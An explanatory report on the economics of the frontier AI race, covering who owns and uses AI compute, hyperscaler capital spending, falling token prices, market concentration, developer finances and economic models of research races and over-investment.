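# Compute concentration and the cost of racing to build frontier AI models: would shared effort bring faster progress with fewer resources?

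## How much compute do frontier developers use, and who owns it?

Frontier AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, build them. The best-resourced are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Each trains its own models, keeps many of its methods secret and sells products similar to the others'. The largest spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing power.

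People disagree about whether this rivalry is a good use of resources. Developers could instead share their research findings, jointly fund a single project, or agree to advance in steps. Comparing those options with the present race requires knowing how much computing capacity exists, who owns it, who uses it, and for what.

### Basic terms

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to develop and run AI models. Because chips differ widely in performance, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI converts other chips by comparing their peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's. Its *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Google's TPUv7 chip, whose peak rate is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as 2.3 million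 H100-equivalents. The conversion compares theoretical peak performance, and how useful a chip is in practice depends on the task.

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference is running the trained model to answer users' requests. Research compute is all the compute a developer uses except for serving users. It includes experiments and the generation of synthetic data (training material that other models produce). The final training run, which produces the released model, is usually a small part of research compute.

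Companies can gain some knowledge from one another's models. Anyone may download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a company gain some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the research behind it.

The last term, opportunity cost, comes from economics and means the value of a resource's best alternative use. SpaceX is an unusually clear example because it develops its own Grok models and also rents out computing capacity. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the company now makes more than half its money from renting to those two customers. Musk has told SpaceX's engineers that wasting chips is a firing offence, and has warned that renting the chips out might be more profitable than developing new AI with them. For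 SpaceX, the opportunity cost of an hour of computing spent on Grok is roughly the rent it could have charged for that hour. The opportunity cost to society can be different, since the best alternative might be a hospital's research project that could never have paid that rent, or a phone that could have used the same memory chips.

### Who owns the chips

Five American companies, known as hyperscalers, own most of the world's AI compute: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. An earlier version of the estimate showed a rise from about 60% to about two-thirds, so the share is uncertain by at least a few percentage points, though it rose in both versions.

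Google holds about a quarter of the total, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that is in chips Google designed itself. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any of the top American hyperscalers. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity Chinese companies rent abroad.

Nobody publishes a register of AI chips, so Epoch AI infers these shares from sales. Nvidia tells investors roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers (about half, in most recent quarters). Epoch AI divides that revenue among the hyperscalers, using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending as a check. The method works better for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia, than for Google and Amazon, which also spend heavily on their own chips.

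### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from cloud companies, several of which also develop their own models. Google and Meta own enormous amounts of hardware, but their frontier AI divisions, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, get only part of it. The rest runs advertising and recommendation systems or, in Google's case, serves outside customers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five developers was using in December 2025, for research and inference combined. Epoch AI calculates each estimate many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, and its intervals cover the middle 90% of the results.

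| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of hardware, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
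| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Own data centres |

The figure for OpenAI is one of the more reliable in these rows, because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power tripled each year and the chips became more efficient, so computing capacity grew even faster, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.7 million, or 17-fold in two years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives a second, independent estimate of 1.64 million, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and the rental prices of the time.

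The Anthropic estimate rests mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's guess is not ideal evidence, and this one is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025. The bill was $6.8 billion, about 42% of OpenAI's, while the power figures suggest a ratio nearer three-quarters. Growth late in the year and cheaper chips could explain the gap. For DeepMind and Meta, the hard part is estimating how each company divides its compute internally. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Meta gives no such number, and Epoch AI describes its own assumption about Meta as "vibe-sy". These figures are too uncertain to show whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute, though SpaceXAI probably had the least of the five developers.

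The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but installation takes time, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were running. If it was 16 million, the five developers had 38% of the world's running compute. A longer installation lag would raise that share by lowering the world total, but it would also mean that DeepMind and Meta had fewer chips running than the medians assume. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half, and OpenAI alone 10% to 15%. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, systems that choose posts and advertisements, and work on images, biology and robotics, among other uses.

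That was a year ago, and the share has probably risen. OpenAI was quadrupling its computing capacity each year while the world total tripled. If two companies started with a combined 20% of the total and kept growing at those relative rates, their share would double in about two and a half years. In spring 2026, outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year.

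The split between research and inference matters as much as the totals when judging waste. Two companies can both run the same experiment when one run would have served them both, but each user request needs its own computation whichever company receives it. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, with roughly $8 billion going to research compute, and gave research the larger share in 2024. Anthropic put most of its 2025 compute spending into research and training. The other developers have published no comparable split. Epoch AI reads Alphabet's accounts as weak evidence that DeepMind used something like a million H100-equivalents for research.

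If we assume, as a rough guide, that half of the five developers' compute went to research, they were using about 3 million H100-equivalents for it at the end of 2025, or a fifth of the compute running worldwide. Any saving from shared frontier research at that time had to come out of that fifth. This is a lot of hardware, but much less than you would expect from the headline figures for AI spending.

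### What the build-out costs

Those headline figures are usually capital spending, meaning what companies pay for buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned at least $640 billion of capital spending for the year. By July they had raised this to between $720 billion and $745 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720 billion to $740 billion as of their results at the end of October. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and Meta had raised the lower end of its range by the same amount. In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

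Other totals differ mostly because they cover different companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives $828 billion, which uses the top of each company's range, includes up to $88 billion for SpaceX and leaves out Oracle. The trend in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which includes Oracle but not SpaceX, pointed to $770 billion. For comparison, Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts hyperscaler spending at $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025.

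These totals include Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and Meta's advertising systems, so none of them is the cost of the race between frontier developers. They also cover equipment and buildings that outlast any one model. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years, and its data centres between seven and forty. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic recorded $8.9 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that money is rent to companies that have already counted the chips as capital spending, so adding it to the totals would count the same hardware twice.

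Hyperscalers' capital spending was growing at about 70% a year and their operating cash flow at about 23%, according to an Epoch AI analysis covered in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX each spent more on capital goods than their operations generated in cash, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Microsoft did not, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

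Negative cash flow and strong demand for chips are both weak evidence about waste. Any company that builds quickly for later customers is likely to have negative cash flow, whether or not the building is wise. Demand for chips comes partly from the racing developers themselves, and if two of them rent cloud capacity to run the same experiments, the duplicated work adds to that demand.

### Rivals as landlords and tenants

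Frontier developers also rent compute from one another. SpaceX rents its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It did so partly because it had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). At that rate, Anthropic pays about $15 billion a year, more than twice its total cloud spending in 2025.

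Google owns more AI compute than anyone, but it rents compute too. Its contract with SpaceX runs from October 2026 to June 2029 and covers roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips for $920 million a month, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). That is a total of about $30 billion, or about $8,400 per chip per month. Google also rents out its own capacity to Anthropic and has signed a deal to supply Meta.

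Renting compute also carries risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, draws on the company's stock-market filing to show that Anthropic has made very large cloud commitments while its customers remain free to leave. On waste, though, these contracts count somewhat in the present system's favour, because when one developer cannot make good use of a data centre, a rival can take it over within months without any joint project.

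The companies trade computing time, but SpaceX still develops Grok, Google develops Gemini and Anthropic develops Claude, each with its own staff and experiments. Two companies renting from the same provider could run the same failed experiment in the same month without either finding out. If the race wastes compute, the waste probably comes more from what the chips are running than from chips sitting idle.

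### Three claims to test

"The race is wasteful" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

Rival developers may duplicate work, with several companies each paying to learn something that one could have learned and shared. Testing this would require comparing the research they did with the research they would have done if they had seen each other's results. Some repetition would remain even if they shared results, because researchers deliberately repeat experiments to check them.

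Firms may spend more on frontier models than society gains from them, when the cost is measured by what the same chips, electricity and people would have produced elsewhere. We can't tell from company accounts whether this is happening. A developer may profit from a better model mostly by taking customers from a rival, which leaves society little better off, or lose money on a model that largely benefits people who never pay for it.

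It can also mean that larger models add little, in which case one has to ask what users would have achieved with a smaller or cheaper model available at the same time.

One of these three claims can be true while another is false. Two rivals might duplicate nearly all of their research and still be worth having, if competition between them lowered prices enough. A monopolist would have no rival to duplicate but could still build a much larger model than anyone needed. Testing any of the three claims requires a comparison with what would have happened if the companies had not raced, which chip counts and spending totals don't measure.

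## How do AI companies compete for customers?

A frontier developer pays most of a model's cost before the model earns any revenue. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a large fixed cost for training the general model, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each kind of use, and a low variable cost for each answer. It cites an estimate of $130 million for the compute used in the final training run of Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, which excludes the cost of earlier experiments. Running a model for customers is cheap by comparison. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for GPT-4o to produce 100,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word), which was probably close to its own cost.

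These costs favour large sellers. A developer with ten times as many customers needs more chips to serve them, but it doesn't need to develop the model again. The same model can also write software, edit reports and plan holidays.

Several companies have similar models. Korinek and Vipra looked at a public ranking from November 2024, in which users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The first model led the second by 37 points, which means users would prefer its answer about 55% of the time. They would prefer its answer to the fourth-ranked model's about 58% of the time. The four developers had all released or updated their models within the previous three months.

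### Why a developer can't easily stop releasing models

Suppose two developers have each spent $1 billion on equally good models, and serving a million tokens costs each of them $2. If both charge $6, either can drop to $5.90 and take many of the other's customers. The other then has a reason to go lower, and this continues until the price is near $2. At that price, sales cover only the cost of serving, so neither company recovers any of its $1 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that the market was close to it.

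Now suppose one of them releases a better model, and customers value the improvement at $3 per million tokens. Older models sell for $2, so the leader can charge almost $5 until its rival catches up. To recover $1 billion, the leader has to earn $250 million a month above its serving costs if catching up takes four months, or $125 million a month if it takes eight.

A developer that stops releasing models saves the cost of the next one, but rivals soon release better ones. It can then keep customers who care about price only by charging less, which leaves less money for research and makes it harder to catch up. Customers who pay by use can easily leave. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from them and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). So stopping while others continue can be costly for a developer, even if all of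 them would earn more by releasing models less often.

Open-weight models shorten the time a closed model can keep a commercial lead. Since January 2026 they have been about four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, slightly further behind than in October 2025. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to an open-weight model without having paid to develop it, so the price of access tends to fall towards the cost of running the model. A closed model may still keep its commercial lead for longer than four months if customers value reliability or support, which the index doesn't measure.

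The events of 2026 fit this account only loosely. OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic by some measures, then recovered with new models and aggressive price cuts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly on models that had become weaker relative to its rivals'. But Anthropic's revenue still grew about 47% that quarter, almost as fast as OpenAI's, and it added more revenue ($5.4 billion against roughly $3.3 billion). In a market growing this fast, a developer with a weaker model may keep growing, but more slowly. Neither company tried stopping, however, and on 22 September they released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other (Nolan, *What AI slowdown?*,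 2026).

### How far have prices fallen?

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the price of input tokens fell about 600-fold, from $60 per million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also much better than GPT-3. It beats GPT-4, which cost $30 in March 2023, on most benchmarks, so the price of at least that level of quality fell 300-fold in about two years.

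Du combined three sources: the prices of 318 models, collected on one day in March 2026 from OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models; Epoch AI's records of 3,237 models; and 62 prices from 2020 to 2026, gathered by hand. Du sorted the hand-gathered prices into three tiers and fitted the curve P(t) = P₀e^(−kt) to each, where P₀ is the starting price, t is time in years and k is the rate of decline. On this curve, the price halves every ln 2 / k years.

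| Tier | Typical input price per million tokens | Prices in sample | Time to halve | Variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 23 | 1.1 years | 19% |
| Middle | $0.50–$5 | 25 | 1.5 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 12 | 3.6 years | 3% |

The flagship curve explains too little of the variation in price to show a clear trend. However, part of the difference between tiers probably comes from sorting models by price. If a flagship is a model that costs more than $5, one whose price falls to $5 no longer counts as a flagship. Du also doesn't apply the cut-offs strictly, and uses GPT-4 at $30 as the start of the middle tier's typical path.

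More recent prices do show a similar split. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the changes during the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI cut the input price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model from $1 to $0.20, five weeks after announcing it. By Woolf's reading of OpenAI's own chart, Luna would otherwise have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese competitor. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol kept its predecessor's price of $5, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at $5 too. (Under Du's cut-offs, neither would count as a flagship.)

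Competition can also bring down the price of a new ability quickly. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, a reasoning model (one that works through many intermediate steps before it answers). In early 2025, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, at $0.55, which was 96% less. Du concludes that o1's high price reflected market power and not cost. This is plausible, but the prices alone don't prove it, since DeepSeek's model might have been cheaper to run or sold at a loss. Reasoning models also use more tokens per task, so a customer's bill can rise while the price per token falls.

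Du dates the start of faster, competition-driven price cuts to May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 and DeepSeek entered the market with a model at $0.14. The statistical evidence for that date is weaker than Du reports, because Du tested every possible date and chose the one with the strongest result, but reported its significance as if no other date had been tested.

Training costs seem to have a limited effect on prices. Across the 18 models Du compared, a model that cost twice as much to train sold for about 35% more per token. The difference shrank to about 9% when Du compared models from the same company and adjusted for size, which was possible for only 12 of them. Neither figure shows whether developers recovered their costs, because Du had no data on how many tokens each company sold.

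### Are the developers making money?

Company accounts are more useful here, though OpenAI's figures come from what it told investors and the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. The results for the third quarter of 2026 were:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | About 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |
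| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | 19% | −150% |

An operating margin is profit from running the business as a share of revenue. OpenAI's margin of −109% means it lost $1.09 for every dollar of sales, or $10.9 billion in total, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. The adjusted figures leave out pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion at OpenAI, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it would bring the loss to about $13.5 billion.

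Anthropic's adjusted profit also leaves out $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that, with all costs included, the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

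Anthropic's results suggest that the Bertrand account is too strong for 2026. During a price war, the company covered almost all its operating expenses, including research. Price cuts and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, or about 3.5% of third-quarter sales. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on compute rented under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year deals.

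Scarce compute may be keeping prices above the cost of serving models. A developer profits from undercutting a rival only if it has the chips to serve the customers it wins. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. They called the comparison difficult, but if it's roughly right, developers can sell all their capacity without cutting prices to cost. Price competition could become much more intense if supply catches up with demand.

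### How concentrated is the market?

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's market share in per cent. If four companies have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Four equally sized companies give 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized companies that would have the same index.

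Du estimates that the market concentration index for AI models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from 2.2 equally sized companies to 4.8. Most of the change comes from OpenAI, whose estimated share fell from 65% to 34%. DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. The four largest companies still had 81% of the market, down from about 95%.

Du calls a market with an index of 2,086 "moderately concentrated", using 2,500 as the threshold for high concentration. American competition authorities lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, so the market is highly concentrated by their current standard. The market shares are also approximations, because Du had no sales volumes. Measured by revenue, concentration could be higher by now. If Anthropic and OpenAI together took 70% of customers' spending on models in the third quarter of 2026, split in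 proportion to their reported revenues, their shares alone would put the index at about 2,600.

This bears on a puzzle about chips. The five hyperscalers' 71% share of AI compute sounds more concentrated than a market in which many companies sell models. But the top four sellers of models have 81% of that market by Du's estimate. No hyperscaler owns more than Google's quarter of the compute, so the index for chip ownership is probably below 2,000. By these measures, the ownership of chips is no more concentrated than the sale of models. The real bottleneck is in making the chips: Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip. (Google's own chips are of a different type.)

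A few companies can hold most of a market and still compete hard if customers can switch between them. Developers don't need to own chips if they can rent them, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic became leading sellers of models.

Chip owners can charge more when compute is scarce. Under Anthropic's costly short-term contracts, for example, the owners took a larger share of what customers paid for Claude, but the number of developers stayed the same. Anthropic is now trying to depend less on such contracts. Nolan reported that it has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also plans to set up its own data centres.

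### Could the competition end?

When Korinek and Vipra first wrote about this market, in September 2023, GPT-4 was clearly ahead and OpenAI had most of the sales. Little more than a year later, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4, and xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

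Korinek and Vipra also saw reasons why the competition might not last, the most basic being the growing cost of keeping up. Spending on compute for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year. If customers pay all developers together $100 billion a year above the cost of serving them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $20 billion a year, at most five can break even. If that cost triples while the $100 billion only doubles, at most three can. Korinek and Vipra didn't claim to know whether costs or revenues would grow faster, and the third-quarter results don't show which will.

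People also tend to keep using the service they know, and a flat monthly subscription discourages them from paying for a second one. Data from users can improve a model and attract more users, but this helps the leader less if each extra batch of data adds less than the one before. Unlike a social network, a chatbot does not become much more useful to one person when others join, so everyone is less likely to end up with the same provider.

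Korinek and Vipra describe another way the leading AI developer may pull further ahead, one that social networks never had. If a developer's best model helps its researchers build the next one, the leader improves faster than its rivals. This was mostly a prediction in 2024. By October 2026 Anthropic had made it central to its business plan, and Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as saying that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed. To weaken this effect, Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring developers to share research results, subject to safety concerns. Most developers published their findings fairly freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, then stopped as competition grew.

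They also worried that large technology companies that control compute could withhold it from competing developers. Their main example was Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and also developed its own models. By 2025, OpenAI was also renting compute from Oracle and CoreWeave.

Investors may accept losses like OpenAI's partly because the market could become less competitive. In the early 2000s, many online platforms lost money for years, until the few that survived began to earn monopoly profits. Investors in AI may be paying for a chance to own one of the survivors.

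### How large a model would a monopolist train?

Even a developer with no rivals would have reasons to improve its model, since a better one attracts new customers and commands a higher price. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, work out how far such a company would go. Their company chooses the number of parameters n, the number of training tokens d and the number of tokens it sells, t. Its costs are

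(6nd + 2nt) / E,

where E is the number of operations a dollar buys. The first term is the cost of training and the second the cost of serving.

Adding parameters without data, or data without parameters, does not improve a model's quality. Doubling both raises quality by only about 23%, because quality grows roughly as the 0.3 power of size. It also quadruples the cost of training and doubles the cost of serving each token. A company maximizes its profit by enlarging the model until the extra revenue no longer covers these extra costs.

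The theory doesn't give this size as a number of parameters, because the size depends on how much customers would pay for quality, which nobody has measured well. It does limit how fast the best size can grow. In Hao and Merrill's default case, where the price customers will pay rises with the logarithm of quality, the best model size grows at most in proportion to E. If the company has already used all the data it can get, cheaper hardware lowers the cost of the same training run but doesn't lead to a larger model.

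Hao and Merrill conclude that training is growing too fast to be profitable, but they compare a limit in dollars with growth in operations. In their default case, with recent improvements in hardware and methods, the best training budget can grow at most 4.1-fold a year. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, but a dollar buys about 37% more operations each year, so spending has been growing only about 3.6-fold, which is within the limit. That doesn't make the spending optimal, because the limit is loose. Their formula for demand curves very close to the default gives a much lower limit, about 1.4-fold.

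The theory also leaves out the experiments that take up most of research compute and the possibility that better models speed up research. Its largest omission, as Hao and Merrill acknowledge, is competition, which could change the result in either direction. Rivals push prices down, which leaves less revenue to pay for a large model. But a company can also win its rivals' customers with a slightly better model. A monopolist has no rivals to win customers from, so a company with competitors may train a larger model than a monopolist would.

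## Do rival developers spend more than society gains?

If competition does lead developers to train larger models, whether those models are too large for society depends on who gains from them. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion on a better model and earns $10 billion from it after the cost of serving customers, for a profit of $2 billion. If $7 billion of those earnings would otherwise have gone to rivals, the companies together have gained only $3 billion from the $8 billion spent. Economists call the $7 billion taken from rivals business stealing.

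Customers may gain too, because many would have paid more than the price. If the new model leaves them $9 billion better off after paying for it, society gains $4 billion overall, while the developer makes $2 billion. If it leaves them only $4 billion better off, society loses $1 billion, but the developer still makes $2 billion.

A developer's incentive to invest is too strong when business stealing exceeds the benefits its investment creates for others, and too weak when those benefits are larger. The benefits include customers' gains and spillovers, meaning knowledge that rivals get without paying for it.

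### The economics of being first

In 1979 the economist Glenn Loury published a model of several firms racing to make the same discovery. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm pays for its research once, at the start, and spending more raises its chance of succeeding in any given year. If a firm makes the discovery at a rate of h per year, its rivals have a combined rate of H, the interest rate is r and the prize is V, then the firm can expect to win, in today's money,

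V × h / (r + h + H).

Suppose five firms would each need ten years on average working alone, so h is 0.1 and H is 0.4, and the interest rate is 5%. If one firm speeds up slightly, its expected winnings rise in proportion to r + H, or 0.45, while the combined expected winnings of all five rise in proportion to r, or 0.05. The firm's incentive to speed up is nine times as strong as the group's, because the group gains only from having the discovery sooner, while the firm also gains from making it instead of a rival. Society would have to value the discovery at nine times the prize for the firm's incentive to be about right.

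Loury concluded that each firm spends too much and that, if research is inefficient on a small scale, too many firms join the race. In his model, firms pay for research in advance, and a firm that faces more rivals spends less. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption so that firms pay year by year and stop when somebody succeeds. With that change, a firm spends more when it has more rivals. Frontier developers pay in both ways, since buying a data centre is a large payment in advance and renting chips is a running cost.

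Also in 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed that an industry can spend too much on research and still make too little progress, because its firms pay separately for the same advance. In 1986, Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston extended the argument to the number of firms. A new firm counts the customers it takes from others as a gain, so too many firms enter when their products are alike. When the products differ, customers benefit from the choice, and too few firms can enter.

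These early race models are a rough fit for AI. As *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out, each firm in them chooses its investment only once, whereas a frontier developer can respond to every rival release. A developer that comes second also keeps selling models and may catch up within months, so the factor of nine is probably far too high. (Newer work, such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), adds a risk of disaster that all the racers share.)

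### A contest for $100 billion

A simpler model leaves out time. Five equal firms compete for a fixed prize of $100 billion, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. A firm that spends x while the others spend y between them can expect to make

100 × x / (x + y) − x

billion dollars. It should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when 100y / (x + y)² = 1. Since the firms are equal, y is 4x, and the solution is x = 16. Each firm spends $16 billion for a one-in-five chance of $100 billion, and expects to make $4 billion. Together they spend $80 billion.

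If all five spent $8 billion instead, each would have the same chance of winning as before, and together they would save $40 billion. But this arrangement would be hard to keep. If the other four spent $8 billion each, the fifth would do best by spending about $24.6 billion, which would raise its chance of winning to 43% and its expected profit from $12 billion to about $19 billion.

Together, n equal firms spend (n − 1)/n of the prize, so two firms would spend half of it and ten would spend 90%. In the model, this spending creates nothing, because the prize is $100 billion however much they spend.

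That is a poor description of AI research, because research improves the products and attracts new uses. Suppose instead that the prize is 10√S billion dollars, where S is total spending in billions of dollars. Quadrupling the spending then doubles the prize. By the same reasoning as before, the five firms spend $81 billion in total for a prize of $90 billion. If they could agree on the total that maximized their combined profit, they would spend $25 billion for a prize of $50 billion, and that profit would rise from $9 billion to $25 billion.

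The firms' profit is only part of what society gains, however. The best level of spending for society depends on how much customers get without paying for it:

| Customers' gain for each dollar of prize | Best total spending for society | Actual spending by five rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $25 billion | $81 billion |
| $0.80 | $81 billion | $81 billion |
| $2 | $225 billion | $81 billion |

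The rivals spend the same amount in every row. That is more than three times what would be best for society if customers gain nothing, but barely a third of it if customers gain $2 for each dollar the companies earn. An estimate of waste in the AI race therefore depends heavily on how much the spending enlarges the prize and how much of the benefit goes to customers.

### An estimate of over-investment

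In July 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, published *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026). The paper presents a contest model in which companies compete for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. In the model, each company commits more capital than the technology's return to society justifies. The paper belongs to the tradition described above and cites Loury, Mankiw and Whinston, and a 1996 paper by Derek Clark and Christian Riis on contests with more than one winner.

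Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's parameters using company accounts and the terms of disclosed deals, and calls the baseline conservative. In that baseline, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, so a third of their investment is excess. If the same share applied to all the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026, the excess would be roughly $240 billion, though not all of that capital spending is on AI.

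The estimate rises to about three times the efficient amount when demand is less elastic, so that lower prices attract little extra use. This is probably because additional capacity then does little to enlarge the market, and a company has to fill it mostly with customers taken from its rivals, which is close to the contest with a fixed prize.

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the same kind of model to compare two outcomes for investment between 2025 and 2030. In the first, AI brings in the revenue the companies expect. In the second, its productivity is half as high and investors withdraw some of their financing. The sector's surplus shrinks as the companies commit more capital, and it can turn negative in the second outcome.

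The report defines this surplus as revenue minus capital spending and debt payments, which leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. If the efficient amount in Rungcharoenkitkul's paper rests on the same definition, then 1.5 measures how far companies overspend relative to what would be best for them as a group, as in the top row of the table above. In that case, the best amount for society would be higher, possibly high enough to remove the excess.

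### How debt makes a bust worse

In the BIS model, a company that commits early gets a head start over its rivals, but it has to decide before it knows how much customers will pay. Borrowing to commit early makes a bust more likely, and the more companies have borrowed, the larger the losses in a bust.

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of AI equipment, and a bust then halves its resale value. If the company had borrowed $20 billion, it could repay the loan by selling 40% of the equipment. If it had borrowed $60 billion, it would still owe $10 billion after selling everything. The likely buyers of specialised AI chips are other AI companies, which would be short of money at the same time, so each sale would push the price down further in what economists call a fire sale.

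Many of the companies also have stakes in one another. A chip maker or hyperscaler invests in an AI developer, which commits to buying its chips or computing power for several years. The BIS calls this circular financing. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends the money on its chips, the chip maker can report $10 billion of sales before any user has paid for AI. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that trouble at one company can spread to others through these links, especially if a few companies are at the centre of the network.

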